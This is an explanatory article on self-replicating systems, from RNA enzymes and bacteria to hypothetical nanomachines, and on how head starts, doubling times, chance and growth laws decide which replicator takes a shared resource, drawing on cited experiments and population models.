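# Replication speed and head starts in contests between self-replicating systems

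## What self-replicating systems are and why their speed matters

A self-replicating system, or replicator, is anything that makes working copies of itself from the resources around it. Bacteria do this, and so do a few molecules, some computer programs and a very small number of machines. Since each copy can make more copies, a population of replicators grows faster as it gets larger, until it runs short of something it needs. Timing therefore matters in two ways. When two replicators depend on the same limited resource, an early start or faster copying may decide which of them ends up with it. And when a replicator is harmful, people who notice it may have very little time to stop it before it causes irreversible loss.

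### Four examples

The clearest case in chemistry is an RNA strand that acts as an enzyme. *Real-Time Detection of a Self-Replicating RNA Enzyme* (Olea and Joyce, 2016) describes one that joins two shorter RNA strands end to end to make another copy of itself. The two copies then separate, and each joins another pair. Copying continues at a constant temperature until the short strands, which chemists have to supply, run out.

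The bacterium *E. coli* needs far less help. It feeds, grows and divides in two. In *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times*, Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010) found that a strain taken from food doubled every 17 to 18 minutes in a rich laboratory broth at 37°C. At the same temperature, it took 51 to 54 minutes, about three times as long, in a sparser medium of defined chemicals. Doubling times outside the laboratory are mostly unknown. They are nearly impossible to measure directly, according to Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), who estimated them for five species in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*. They divided the number of mutations a species picks up per generation in the laboratory by the number it accumulates per year in the wild, which gives the length of a generation in years. The doubling time quoted for a bacterium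 is therefore usually that of a well-fed population, and it poorly predicts how fast a hungry one will grow.

The first software replicators were numbers. The history *From Idea to Reality* credits them to Nils Aall Barricelli, who began running experiments in 1953 on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His simplest rule used a long strip of squares. A whole number *n* in one square put a copy of itself *n* squares away at the next step, in a direction that depended on its sign. If two numbers' copies fell on the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. Empty squares were the resource the numbers needed to replicate, as other people's computers are for a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network.

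Self-copying machines exist mostly as designs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a long survey of the field, includes a small LEGO robot that has demonstrated replication and a Moon factory that NASA proposed in the early 1980s but nobody has built. The factory would weigh 100 tons and take a year to build a copy of itself.

### Growth by doubling

Suppose a single replicator lands on an untouched resource, its population doubles every hour, and the resource is full at hour 30, when there are about a billion replicators. The resource is a quarter full at hour 28 and half full at hour 29. A resource twice as large would fill only one hour later. Ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024, so at hour 20 the resource is only about 0.1% full. Someone who projected the growth of those first 20 hours forward in a straight line would expect the resource to last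 more than two years.

The growth rate (*r*) is the fraction by which a population grows per unit of time while resources are plentiful. If a population starts at *N*₀, then after a time *t* it has reached

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(*rt*)

The doubling time (*T*) is the time at which e^(*rT*) equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*T* = ln 2 / *r*, or about 0.693 / *r*

The rate applies at every instant to the whole current population, including members just added, so a rate of 0.693 per hour produces a gain of 100% over an hour, not 69%. The original form of the RNA enzyme grew at 0.03 per minute, so it doubled every 23 minutes. An improved form grew at 0.14 per minute and doubled every 5 minutes. The version that Olea and Joyce altered to release a fluorescent signal when copied was much slower, growing at 0.61 per hour and doubling every 1.1 hours.

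No population keeps this up. Continuous exponential growth, as Freitas and Merkle set out, requires abundant materials, energy and information, somewhere for waste to go, room to move, and freedom from heavy losses. The usual way to write down the effect of a limited resource is the logistic equation,

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

in which *K*, the resource ceiling, is the largest total population that the resource can support. While *N* is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At half the ceiling each replicator contributes only half as much growth as it did at the start, and near the ceiling growth dies away, which gives an S-shaped curve. The fluorescence from the RNA enzyme followed such a curve closely. The hourly example above ignores this slowing and so makes the last few hours too dramatic, but at hour 20, with 99.9% of the resource still free, the correction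 is negligible.

Doubling time is easy to confuse with generation time, the time one replicator needs to make one copy. The two are equal if every replicator makes one copy at a time, every copy works and nothing ever breaks. If a machine takes an hour to make a copy and these conditions hold, the population doubles each hour, and one machine becomes about a million in 20 hours. Defects and wear lengthen the doubling time, even though the generation time is still one hour. If half the copies are defective, the population grows by a factor of 1.5 each hour, the doubling time is 1.7 hours, and there are about 3,300 machines after 20 hours. If a fifth of the existing machines also wear out each hour, the factor falls to 1.3, the doubling time rises to 2.6 hours, and there are about 190 machines after 20 hours.

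Freitas and Merkle express the same thing in rates, with the growth rate equal to the birth rate minus the death rate. Compared with no deaths, a death rate half the birth rate makes the doubling time twice as long, and one nine-tenths of the birth rate makes it ten times as long. When the two rates are equal the population stays constant, and when deaths exceed births it shrinks, however quickly each individual copies itself. Growth also slows when devices stop replicating. In one of their examples, each device builds two daughters per cycle, giving nine devices after two cycles, but only seven if each device stops after its first two daughters.

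A self-replicating system can grow in number only if it makes copies faster than they are lost. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes an RNA molecule only 45 units long that can build its complementary strand, which serves as its template, and, in a separate reaction, itself. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% in 72 days. The molecule has a half-life of about 117 days, so roughly a third of it would decay in that time. Self-copying is a striking result for so small a molecule, but at these rates its population could not grow.

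The range of possible speeds is enormous. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine built or proposed artificial systems, and found that time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass: a replicator ten thousand times heavier takes about ten times as long. For machines this is a loose guide at best, since most of the nine were designs and the LEGO robot was far quicker than the trend. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings whatever the replicator is. For industrial machinery that needs between a month and a year per copy, they put this at 2 to 20 years. For a hypothetical microscopic machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, 20 doublings take five and a half hours. (The book gives two and a half days, apparently a slip of a decimal place.)

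### Rivals and responders

In one kind of contest, two replicators multiply by drawing on the same limited resource, so each leaves less for the other. Two strains of bacteria in a flask of broth can compete this way without harming each other directly. They end up dividing the resource between them, possibly unevenly. A head start (*h*) here is how long one replicator multiplies before its rival starts.

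A contest between a replicator and the people trying to stop it is different, because people reproduce slowly and most of what they use against a pest or a program does not replicate at all. A stock of such countermeasures is a fixed defence, which may be large but grows only when somebody adds to it. The head start in this case is the time the replicator has before any response begins. Since people want to stop the replicator rather than win a share of the resource for one of their own, their success depends on whether the response arrives before the damage becomes permanent.

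The two contests can overlap, because people may release a counter-replicator, a self-copying system meant to stop another one. Whether it behaves like a rival depends on what it consumes. Freitas and Merkle distinguish populations that compete for the same inputs from populations in which one consumes the other. They describe the second case with the Lotka–Volterra equations, the simplest mathematical model of predators and prey. In this model, predators multiply according to how much prey they eat, and both populations can rise and fall in cycles, as those of the Canadian lynx and the snowshoe hare do. A counter-replicator that feeds on its target is a predator in this sense, so it has less to feed on as it reduces the target's population.

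The contest with human responders begins at release, when a replicator starts to multiply in surroundings where nobody controls its supplies or can simply shut it down. A culture growing in a sealed tank has not been released. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, made the same distinction in guidelines it drew up in 1999 and 2000 with the help of Freitas and Merkle. Their first principle for developers is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. One of the safeguards they propose is to make a device depend on an artificial "vitamin" that no natural environment contains. The self-copying RNA enzyme already has similar protection, since it needs strands that chemists make for it.

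Detection comes later, when the population reaches the detection threshold, the size at which monitoring reliably picks up a replicator. This threshold depends as much on the monitoring as on the replicator. Olea and Joyce used an instrument to monitor a prepared tube with a known starting quantity from the first minute, and still needed two to three hours to distinguish the signal from the background. At the measured growth rate, the enzyme had multiplied three- to sixfold by then.

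The point of irreversible loss is the population size or extent of spread after which people can no longer undo the damage. It can lie well below the resource ceiling. For example, if an invader exterminates a species that lived only on one island, removing the invader does not bring the species back. The response window is the time a replicator takes to grow from the detection threshold to the point of irreversible loss, so it depends on the doubling time. Suppose monitoring detects the hourly doubler when it holds 0.1% of its resource, and the loss becomes permanent at 50%. The replicator doubles about nine times between those thresholds, which gives people about nine hours to respond. If it doubled once a day, they would have about nine days.

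### Von Neumann, Dyson and Drexler

By the 1910s, novelists and other writers were imagining self-copying machines out of control. The theory came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to know how to design machines complicated enough to solve hard scientific problems and looked to living things for ideas. *From Idea to Reality* describes his 1948 scheme as having a building unit that constructs any machine from a description on a tape, a copying unit that duplicates the tape, and a control unit that runs the other two. When the tape describes the whole assembly, the assembly builds another one and gives it a copy of the tape. The tape is used twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy without interpreting. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

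Von Neumann allowed his machines a practically unlimited supply of parts, but he saw that if the parts are too large and too capable, defining them assumes away the problem of self-reproduction. The same concern applies to quick replicators like the RNA enzyme, which receives its copies half made. He also held that calling a machine fast or slow requires specifying the surroundings it works in. His design left out fuel, energy and repair, and he worked out only one version in detail, a pattern of some 200,000 squares on a grid, before he died in 1957. He had therefore shown that machine self-reproduction was logically possible, but not how quickly a physical machine could do it. He did note that once a self-reproducing thing exists, "there will be many of them, at least if the milieu is reasonable."

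Arthur Burks edited von Neumann's papers on the subject for publication in 1966, and by 1970 the physicist Freeman Dyson was using self-copying machines as thought experiments in a lecture that Freitas and Merkle summarise. In a second lecture, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, given at Birkbeck College in London in May 1972, Dyson (1972) imagined a single "egg machine" whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. One sentence of this otherwise hopeful talk warned that unwise use of such a technology would be "a rapid road to ecological disaster", though wise use would be an equally rapid way out of poverty. Dyson expected the machines always to remain under human control, so the disaster he had in mind was misuse rather than escape. He was more cautious about artificial organisms. He considered releasing them into the environment more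 dangerous than keeping them in tanks, and thought it should be done only with a deep understanding of the ecological consequences.

Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, made speed central to the worry about self-replicating machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined an assembler, a machine smaller than a cell that builds things atom by atom. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he assumed that a complete replicator contains a billion atoms and places a million atoms per second, so it can copy itself in 1,000 seconds. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also make copies, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, and in less than a day they would weigh a ton. This arithmetic is correct. If the atoms are mostly carbon, the population reaches a ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours. But the calculation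 assumes a bottle of chemicals in which the ingredients are always within reach and no copy ever fails.

Drexler then considered what replicators could do in the open environment. Tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he warned that people who had not prepared might be unable to stop such replicators, because they could be hardy and tiny and could multiply across a wide area very quickly. This possibility became known as "gray goo", and Robert Freitas later tested it with calculations.

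## How a head start becomes a share of the resource

Drexler calculated the growth of a single population without competitors. If two replicators use the same resource and multiply at the same speed, their final shares depend on how many doublings the leader completes before its rival starts. If their speeds differ, the size of the resource also matters, because a faster latecomer needs time to catch up before the resource runs out.

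### Equal speeds

Suppose two replicators each start from a single copy and double every hour, but one starts three hours earlier. By the time the second starts, the first has doubled three times and has eight copies. An hour later the counts are 16 and 2, then 32 and 4. The difference grows, but the ratio stays at eight to one. When the resource runs out, the leader makes up eight-ninths of the population, or about 89%.

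A head start *h* contains *h*/*T* doublings, so the leader is 2^(*h*/*T*) times as numerous as its rival from the moment the rival starts. Dividing that ratio by itself plus one gives

leader's final share = 1 / (1 + 2^(−*h*/*T*))

| Head start, in doublings | Leader's copies for each rival copy | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |
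| 5 | 32 | 97% |
| 7 | 128 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

After the first few rows, the leader has little left to gain, but each further doubling still roughly halves the rival's share. By the same formula, a 90% share requires a lead of 3.2 doublings, and a 99% share requires 6.6.

The effect of a lead measured in hours depends on the doubling time. For the *E. coli* strain that Irwin and colleagues timed, an hour's lead over an identical rival would amount to 3.4 doublings and about 91% of the resource in rich broth, but only 1.1 doublings and 69% in their sparser medium. An hour's lead would give almost no advantage to industrial machinery that takes a month to double.

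A larger starting number works like a head start. If one side begins with 100 copies and the other with one, the larger side is in effect 6.6 doublings ahead, because 2^6.6 is about 100. With both effects combined, the ratio between the populations is the starting ratio multiplied by 2^(*h*/*T*). The size of the resource does not change this ratio, because a resource a million times larger gives both populations about 20 more doublings.

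### When the resource runs short

Growth slows near the resource ceiling, and one might expect a small late population to gain ground while the large one is slowing down. Under the logistic equation it does not, because both populations draw on what is left of the same resource. With two replicators the equation becomes

d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ*N*ᵢ(1 − (*N*₁ + *N*₂)/*K*), for *i* = 1 and 2

The bracket now contains the combined population, so a handful of copies beside a billion rivals slow down as much as the rivals do.

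Pierre-François Verhulst published the single-population equation in 1838, and Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended it to competing species in the 1920s. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives their general version, in which each species has its own ceiling and its own coefficient for how strongly the other species limits its growth. The shared equation above is the special case in which both species have the same ceiling and every copy takes up the same amount of the resource.

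To see what happens to the ratio, divide each equation by its own population and subtract one from the other:

d/d*t* ln(*N*₁/*N*₂) = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)(1 − (*N*₁ + *N*₂)/*K*)

If the growth rates are equal, the right-hand side is always zero, so the ratio stays the same from the day the rival starts until the end. In *Giant fluctuations in logistic growth*, Houchmandzadeh (2018) gives the solution for any pair of speeds. The factor by which the first population has multiplied equals the factor for the second raised to the power *r*₁/*r*₂. He also points out that the same relation holds for any slowdown, logistic or not, that reduces both growth rates in the same proportion.

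Both populations stop growing at the ceiling, whatever the split between them. Nothing then moves the shares back towards 50%, so the head start has a permanent effect. In the general Lotka–Volterra version, two species with equal ceilings settle into a stable mixture if each limits its own growth more than the other's, and the order of arrival then has no lasting effect.

The factor 2^(*h*/*T*) also applies only if the leader has used little of the resource when the rival starts. If the leader has already used most of the resource, its growth has slowed and the rival has little left to grow on.

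### A faster latecomer

Now suppose the first mover has a doubling time *T*₁ and the latecomer a shorter one, *T*₂. The ratio of their populations shifts steadily in the latecomer's favour, and the latecomer catches up if the resource lasts long enough.

Let *D* be the number of doublings that take one copy to half the ceiling, so that *D* = log₂(*K*/2). The first mover needs a time *DT*₁ to get there. The latecomer starts *h* later and needs *DT*₂. If they arrive together they have half the resource each, and this happens when

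*h* = *D*(*T*₁ − *T*₂)

If the head start is shorter than the one that produces a tie, the latecomer ends up with more than half of the resource. Growth slows as the resource runs out, but this does not change the head start needed for a tie, because both populations slow by the same factor and the ratio of their doubling times stays constant.

Suppose *D* is 30, which corresponds to a ceiling of about two billion copies, and the doubling times are 60 and 54 minutes. Then *h* is 30 times 6 minutes, or three hours. The faster replicator can start up to three hours late and still take the larger part. When it starts, its rival already has eight copies, a lead that would be worth 89% against an opponent of equal speed. Solving the shared equation for other delays gives these results:

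| Delay of the faster replicator | Its final share |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 32% |
| 5 hours | 18% |
| 6 hours | 10% |

The shares change gradually around the tie, so a replicator that starts an hour too late to tie still gets a third of the resource. In the top row, where both start at the same time, a doubling time only 10% shorter gives the same advantage as a three-hour head start between equally fast replicators, because the difference accumulates over some 30 doublings.

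A larger resource allows more doublings, which favours speed. Each time the resource doubles in size, *D* goes up by one and the latecomer can start another *T*₁ − *T*₂ later and still tie, which is six minutes in the example. With a resource a thousand times larger, *D* is about 40 and the head start that produces a tie rises to four hours, so a latecomer that starts three hours behind now takes 67%. With a resource a thousand times smaller, *D* is about 20, a two-hour head start produces a tie, and a first mover with the same three-hour head start takes 68%. These shifts are modest for thousandfold changes in size. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) derives that the time a logistic population takes to grow from one individual to near its ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the ceiling.

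Bacteria face a similar trade-off each time they reach fresh food, because cells pause before growing and some strains pause longer than others. Manhart, Adkar and Shakhnovich (2016), in *Tradeoffs between microbial growth phases lead to frequency-dependent and non-transitive selection*, modelled two strains that differ in this lag time and in growth rate. In their model, growth stops abruptly when the food runs out. If both strains produce the same number of cells per unit of food, the condition for neither to gain on the other, rewritten in doubling times, is still the tie condition above.

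Their version also shows that the outcome depends on the amount of food per founding cell. The strain that starts sooner gains below a critical amount, and the strain that grows faster gains above it. If both replicators in the example began with a thousand copies instead of one, *D* would fall from 30 to about 20 and the tie would come at two hours, as if the resource were a thousand times smaller.

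Some head starts are too long for a latecomer to overcome, however fast it replicates. Once the first mover has half the resource, a latecomer cannot get more than the other half unless it can displace existing copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *total nano domination* describes an extreme case in which a hundred groups are working on self-replicating nanotechnology and one succeeds a week before the rest. If its machines can spread through the Earth in two days, a figure the essay credits to Freitas, they will have done so days before any other group succeeds.

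Yudkowsky then raised two objections to this story. Having the most machines does not by itself provide weapons or a way to govern, which take much more design work. Self-replication also comes in degrees: a machine might build 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need a chip from a conventional factory. By the time one country had a complete replicator, its rivals might be making nearly complete ones. The head start *h* would then have no clear beginning, which makes it much harder to define for a technology that several groups are developing in stages than for a bacterium dropped into broth.

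### Luck in the first few copies

The formulas so far treat growth as perfectly regular from the first copy onwards. Real copies fail at random, and while there are only a few, a run of failures can end the whole lineage.

The simplest model of this is a birth–death process, in which every copy produces another at an average rate *b* and disappears at an average rate *d*, independently of the others. Let *q* be the probability that the line of a single founder eventually dies out. The first event is a death with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), and then the line is finished. Otherwise it is a birth, and then two independent lines both have to die out, which happens with probability *q*². Therefore

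*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*, and the second is correct when births outnumber deaths. A population with *z* founders dies out only if every founder's line does, so the probability of extinction is (*d*/*b*)^*z*. *Single-cell mutational burden distributions in birth-death processes* (2023) derives this result as the limit for large populations.

If the death rate is half the birth rate, a population started by a single founder dies out half the time, and one started by ten founders dies out about once in a thousand. If the death rate is nine-tenths of the birth rate, the population dies out 90% of the time with one founder, 35% of the time with ten, and about once in 38,000 with a hundred. At that higher death rate, a leader with eight copies has a 43% chance of dying out, while a leader with several thousand has almost no chance of dying out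 by accident.

Alexander and MacLean (2020), in *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, tested whether founding cells succeed or fail independently. They started hundreds of cultures of a drug-resistant bacterium with about one to three cells each. At one-eighth of the drug concentration needed to stop a standard culture of 100,000 cells, a single cell founded a visible population only 3 to 5% as often as it did without the drug. A model that gave each cell a fixed, independent chance of success fitted the results across roughly a thousandfold range of starting numbers. If each cell had a 5% chance, at least one of a hundred founders would succeed more than 99% of the time.

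Lines that survive also differ, because some grow quickly from the start and others stay at a few copies for a while. Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, simulated epidemics that began with one infected person in a population of a million. Once many people were infected, every surviving epidemic followed nearly the same curve, but they peaked at different times. The early randomness had a lasting effect, a shift in time equivalent to a head start or a delay.

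In a birth–death process, a line that is twice as large as average when steady growth sets in is one doubling time ahead of schedule. The sizes of surviving lines from single founders follow an exponential distribution, and the middle 90% span a factor of 58, or nearly six doublings. Luck on this scale can outweigh a short head start. If two equally fast lines with doubling time *T* both survive, the one that starts *h* later ends up with the larger share with probability 1/(1 + 2^(*h*/*T*)). That is 11% for a head start of three doublings and 0.1% for ten.

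Houchmandzadeh found the same effect in the shared logistic model without any deaths. If two equally fast replicators start together from one copy each, every possible final split is equally likely, so a share near 1% is as probable as one near 50%. The spread depends on the number of founders and hardly at all on the size of the resource. If one side has eight copies when the other has one, the leader's expected share is 89%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 8,000 copies against 1,000, the expected share is the same, but the standard deviation is 0.3 points. Chance also matters less when speeds differ greatly. If one replicator grows twice as fast as the other and the resource is large, the regular equations are nearly right even for single founders.

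*Predicting the outcome of competition when fitness inequality is variable* reports simulations in which the fitter competitor dominated reliably only when the founding populations were large enough to avoid chance extinction. Faster growth reduced the number of founders needed.

An experiment with roundworms shows how rare arrivals and rapid growth can together let one strain dominate a gut. Vega and Gore (2017), in *Stochastic assembly produces heterogeneous communities in the Caenorhabditis elegans intestine*, fed germ-free worms an even mixture of red and yellow *E. coli* for eight days. The two colours competed on nearly equal terms, and across all the worms the bacteria were 58% red. But individual worms mostly contained one colour or the other. Each worm had eaten about 10,000 bacteria, of which fewer than one in a thousand survived and stuck to the gut wall.

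Vega and Gore explained this with a shared logistic model that included births, deaths and the slow arrival of new bacteria. They used a birth rate of 0.6 per hour and a death rate of 0.54, so nine arrivals in ten would leave no lasting colony. At the slowest arrival rate they simulated, one bacterium every ten hours, successful colonists arrive about 100 hours apart. An established colony doubles every 11.6 hours, so a typical gap gives the first colony a head start of 8.7 doublings, which is a 99.8% share of the gut under the share formula.

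The model implies that more frequent arrivals should even out the mixture. When Vega and Gore fed worms at much higher bacterial densities, most guts did come close to the mixture outside. The model also implies that the size of the gut population should not matter, because differences in arrival time are "frozen in" to the final split. Worms with better immune defences held about a seventh as many bacteria, but their guts changed from one-colour to mixed at a similar feeding density.

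The model's fit was imperfect, since the change came at about ten times the predicted density and worms varied more than predicted. The birth and death rates were at the high end of the plausible range, which maximises the role of chance. Direct estimates of the death rate were several times lower and would bring a single colonist's chance of failure closer to a half.

### Where the assumptions give way

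The share formula and the tie condition assume a well-mixed resource, in which every copy has equal access to what is left. A replicator that has to travel to reach new supplies can grow much more slowly than its copying speed would allow. The formula and the condition also assume that growth rates stay constant until the resource runs short, that both replicators use the same amount of it per copy, and that neither attacks, poisons or displaces the other.

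How much food each strain needs per cell affects how long the contest lasts. In the model that Manhart and colleagues analysed, a strain that starts late but grows quickly benefits from using food sparingly, because this leaves more time to catch up. A strain that starts early but grows slowly benefits from wasting food, because the food then runs out before its rival can multiply. But a strain that both starts later and grows more slowly loses ground no matter how efficiently it uses food.

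Constant growth rates are only a rough approximation. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) grew pairs of closely related *E. coli* strains together in a simple glucose medium, starting each mutant at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the population. In about 80% of the pairs, one strain's advantage over the other depended on how common it was, and usually shrank as it became more common. Part of this effect can occur even with constant growth rates, because the food runs out sooner when the faster strain is in the majority, leaving it less time to gain on the slower one.

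But the growth rates also changed with the mixture. Both mutants and their ancestor grew faster when the ancestor was in the majority, even while food was still plentiful. In two pairs, the advantage switched between strains depending on which was common. Competition for a single resource cannot produce that reversal, so the strains must have been affecting each other in some other way.

A head start can also give a larger advantage than the extra copies alone would provide. Román, Nebhut and colleagues (2026), in *Bioluminescence may be affected by strain assembly history in a marine symbiont*, grew three strains of a luminous bacterium from the light organ of a single fish. The fastest strain doubled about every 50 minutes, and the slowest about every hour and a half. At those rates, the fastest strain, starting four hours late, should have caught up with the slowest nine hours into the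 experiment and then overtaken it. But strains with a four-hour head start were still dominant at ten hours, and samples at 24 hours showed the same trend. A hundredfold advantage in starting numbers had much the same effect. Part of the discrepancy may be because the team measured growth rates at room temperature but ran the timing experiment in shaken cultures at 26°C. The early strains may also have changed the medium in ways that slowed the growth of later ones.

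Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, depart from the formula in another way. *Priority effects in a planktonic bloom-forming marine diatom* compared three strains whose growth rates did not differ significantly, at 0.69 to 0.76 divisions a day. For strains this similar, the formula gives a nearly even split when they start together and about the same benefit to whichever starts first. When introduced together, strains A and B came close to an even split, at 58 to 42, but A and C split the culture 94 to 6. Arriving first raised C's share against A from 6% to 76%, while B's share did not measurably increase when it arrived before A.

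## Whether the first or the fastest replicator wins

The calculations so far assumed that each copy multiplies at the same rate however many others of its kind there are, but this isn't true of many replicators. Copies of some replicators hinder each other as they become common, which gives a rare rival time to establish itself. Others help each other multiply, so a small lead can grow until the rival dies out. An early occupant can also keep its place by making conditions worse for later arrivals.

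### Three outcomes from one growth law

A single equation covers slower and faster growth than exponential:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*

Here *x* is the size of the population, *k* is a constant for how fast the replicator copies itself, and the exponent *p* sets how the growth rate depends on population size. If *p* is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *p* is ½, a population four times as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *p* is 2, a population twice as large grows four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The equation then gives an infinite population after twice the first doubling time, though a real population would run out of resources before that.

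To see what this does to competitors, Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, hold the total population fixed, following an argument by the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. Imagine a vat that is always full. Fresh resource flows in, and each new copy pushes an existing one over the rim, whichever kind it happens to be. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the shares of two replicators, then

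d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *k*ᵢ*x*ᵢ^*p* − *φx*ᵢ, for *i* = 1 and 2

where *φ* is the overflow rate that keeps the shares adding up to 1. Dividing each equation by its own share and subtracting one from the other removes the overflow:

d/d*t* ln(*x*₁/*x*₂) = *k*₁*x*₁^(*p*−1) − *k*₂*x*₂^(*p*−1)

When *p* is 1, the right-hand side is *k*₁ − *k*₂, so the replicator with the larger *k* gains steadily from any starting point and eventually displaces the other. The contest continues indefinitely, unlike in a flask that fills once, where it stops at a ceiling. For the earlier pair, with doubling times of 60 and 54 minutes, the ratio of the faster replicator to the slower one doubles every nine hours in the vat. The descendants of a single fast copy among a billion slow ones would therefore draw level in about 11 days.

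When *p* is ½, each copy's growth rate is *k*/√*x*, so a replicator grows faster per copy when it is rarer. The shares settle where the two rates are equal, at *x*₁/*x*₂ = (*k*₁/*k*₂)². If one replicator's *k* is twice the other's, they end up at 80% and 20%, whichever came first.

When *p* is 2, each copy replicates at a rate of *kx*, so being common is an advantage. A newcomer gains on the incumbent only if its *kx* is larger. A newcomer with twice the incumbent's *k* loses unless it starts with more than half the incumbent's numbers, and one with ten times the *k* needs more than a tenth. If both have the same *k* and start at a split of 51 to 49, the more numerous one eventually replaces the other.

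| Exponent *p* | Outcome for a newcomer with twice the incumbent's *k* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 80% |
| 0.8 | Settles at 97% |
| 0.9 | Settles at 99.9% |
| 1 | Takes everything |
| 1.1 | Takes everything if it starts with more than 0.1% of the incumbent's numbers |
| 1.5 | Takes everything if it starts with more than 25% |
| 2 | Takes everything if it starts with more than 50% |

Small departures from exponential growth therefore make little practical difference. At an exponent of 0.99, the slower replicator survives in theory, but *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest* points out that its share of a finite population would amount to less than one individual. At 1.1, a fast newcomer still wins from a very small start.

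### Molecules that stick to their copies

Günter von Kiedrowski reported the first artificial self-copying molecule in 1986. It was a strand of six DNA units that lined up two shorter strands, which then joined into a copy of it. The copy tended to stick to the original, and a paired strand cannot copy anything. *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry* recounts that growth therefore followed a square-root law. Chemists have since made what Meszéna and Szathmáry call "a whole zoo" of replicators that behave this way.

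The square root comes from the pairing. Two free strands have to meet to form a pair, so pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of free strands. They separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. Once these rates balance and most strands are paired, the number of free strands increases only with the square root of the total, and only free strands can make copies. The RNA enzyme that Olea and Joyce studied grows exponentially because its copies separate.

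In 1989 Eörs Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih showed that square-root replicators with different speeds can coexist indefinitely, a result biologists came to call the "survival of everybody". Taken literally, the result is too strong. When *p* is below 1 in the growth law, growth per copy rises without limit as a population shrinks, which would mean that no replicator could ever die out.

*The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás, Szathmáry and colleagues, 2026) models the pairing and separation of strands directly. A rare strand seldom meets a partner, so it grows exponentially at a finite maximum rate. If that rate is below the overflow rate, the strand disappears. This limits how many kinds can coexist, and increasing the supply of building blocks lowers that number. Finite population size also limits coexistence. In simulations in *Stochastic parabolic growth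 promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, the vast majority of replicators survived when populations were large and copying rates were similar.

When an exponential replicator competes with one that follows the square-root law, the outcome depends on how much food there is. Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, analysed this contest in a vat with a limited inflow. Suppose the exponential replicator needs a food concentration above 1 in the inflow to survive alone, and the square-root replicator has twice its rate constant. By their formula, the exponential replicator dies out whenever the inflow concentration is below 5, because its rival keeps food too scarce.

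Above an inflow of 5, all the extra food goes to the exponential replicator. At an inflow of 20, it outnumbers its rival by about 15 to 4. Kovács and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where an exponential replicator absorbs any increase in the total population even if it copies more slowly than the others. Its rivals keep their old numbers, but in a changing environment chance can eventually eliminate them.

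### Selection for speed in a test tube

The best-known demonstration that a faster replicator can overtake a more numerous one predates most of this theory. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to RNA molecules if they only had to multiply as quickly as possible. They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture into a fresh tube, and they repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They gradually cut the interval to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

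After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the ninth, the full-length molecule had vanished from the product. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their original length. Because they were shorter and took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the original RNA, they produced about 15 times as many new molecules in the same time. The shorter length accounts for a factor of about six, and Mills and colleagues inferred that the molecules had also become better at working with the enzyme. They measured these rates with more RNA than the enzyme could handle at once, so the factor of 15 does not translate directly into doubling times.

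Although short molecules must have begun as rare variants among a great many full-length ones, they won because they copied faster. Repeated transfer, like the overflowing vat, keeps providing fresh resources to compete for, so a difference in speed keeps adding up. But speed alone could decide the outcome only because the experimenters supplied everything else the molecules needed. The winning molecule had lost most of the virus's genes and could not have copied itself without a steady supply of enzyme.

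### Replicators that need each other

Growth can be faster than exponential if copies help one another. In the hypercycle, which Eigen and Schuster proposed for the origin of life, several kinds of molecule form a ring and each helps the next to copy itself. Copying requires two molecules to meet, so if the whole ring grows in step, its growth rises with the square of its numbers. According to *Hypercycle*, once one ring has won, even a more efficient one is very unlikely to replace it. Theorists have used this to explain why life has a single genetic code.

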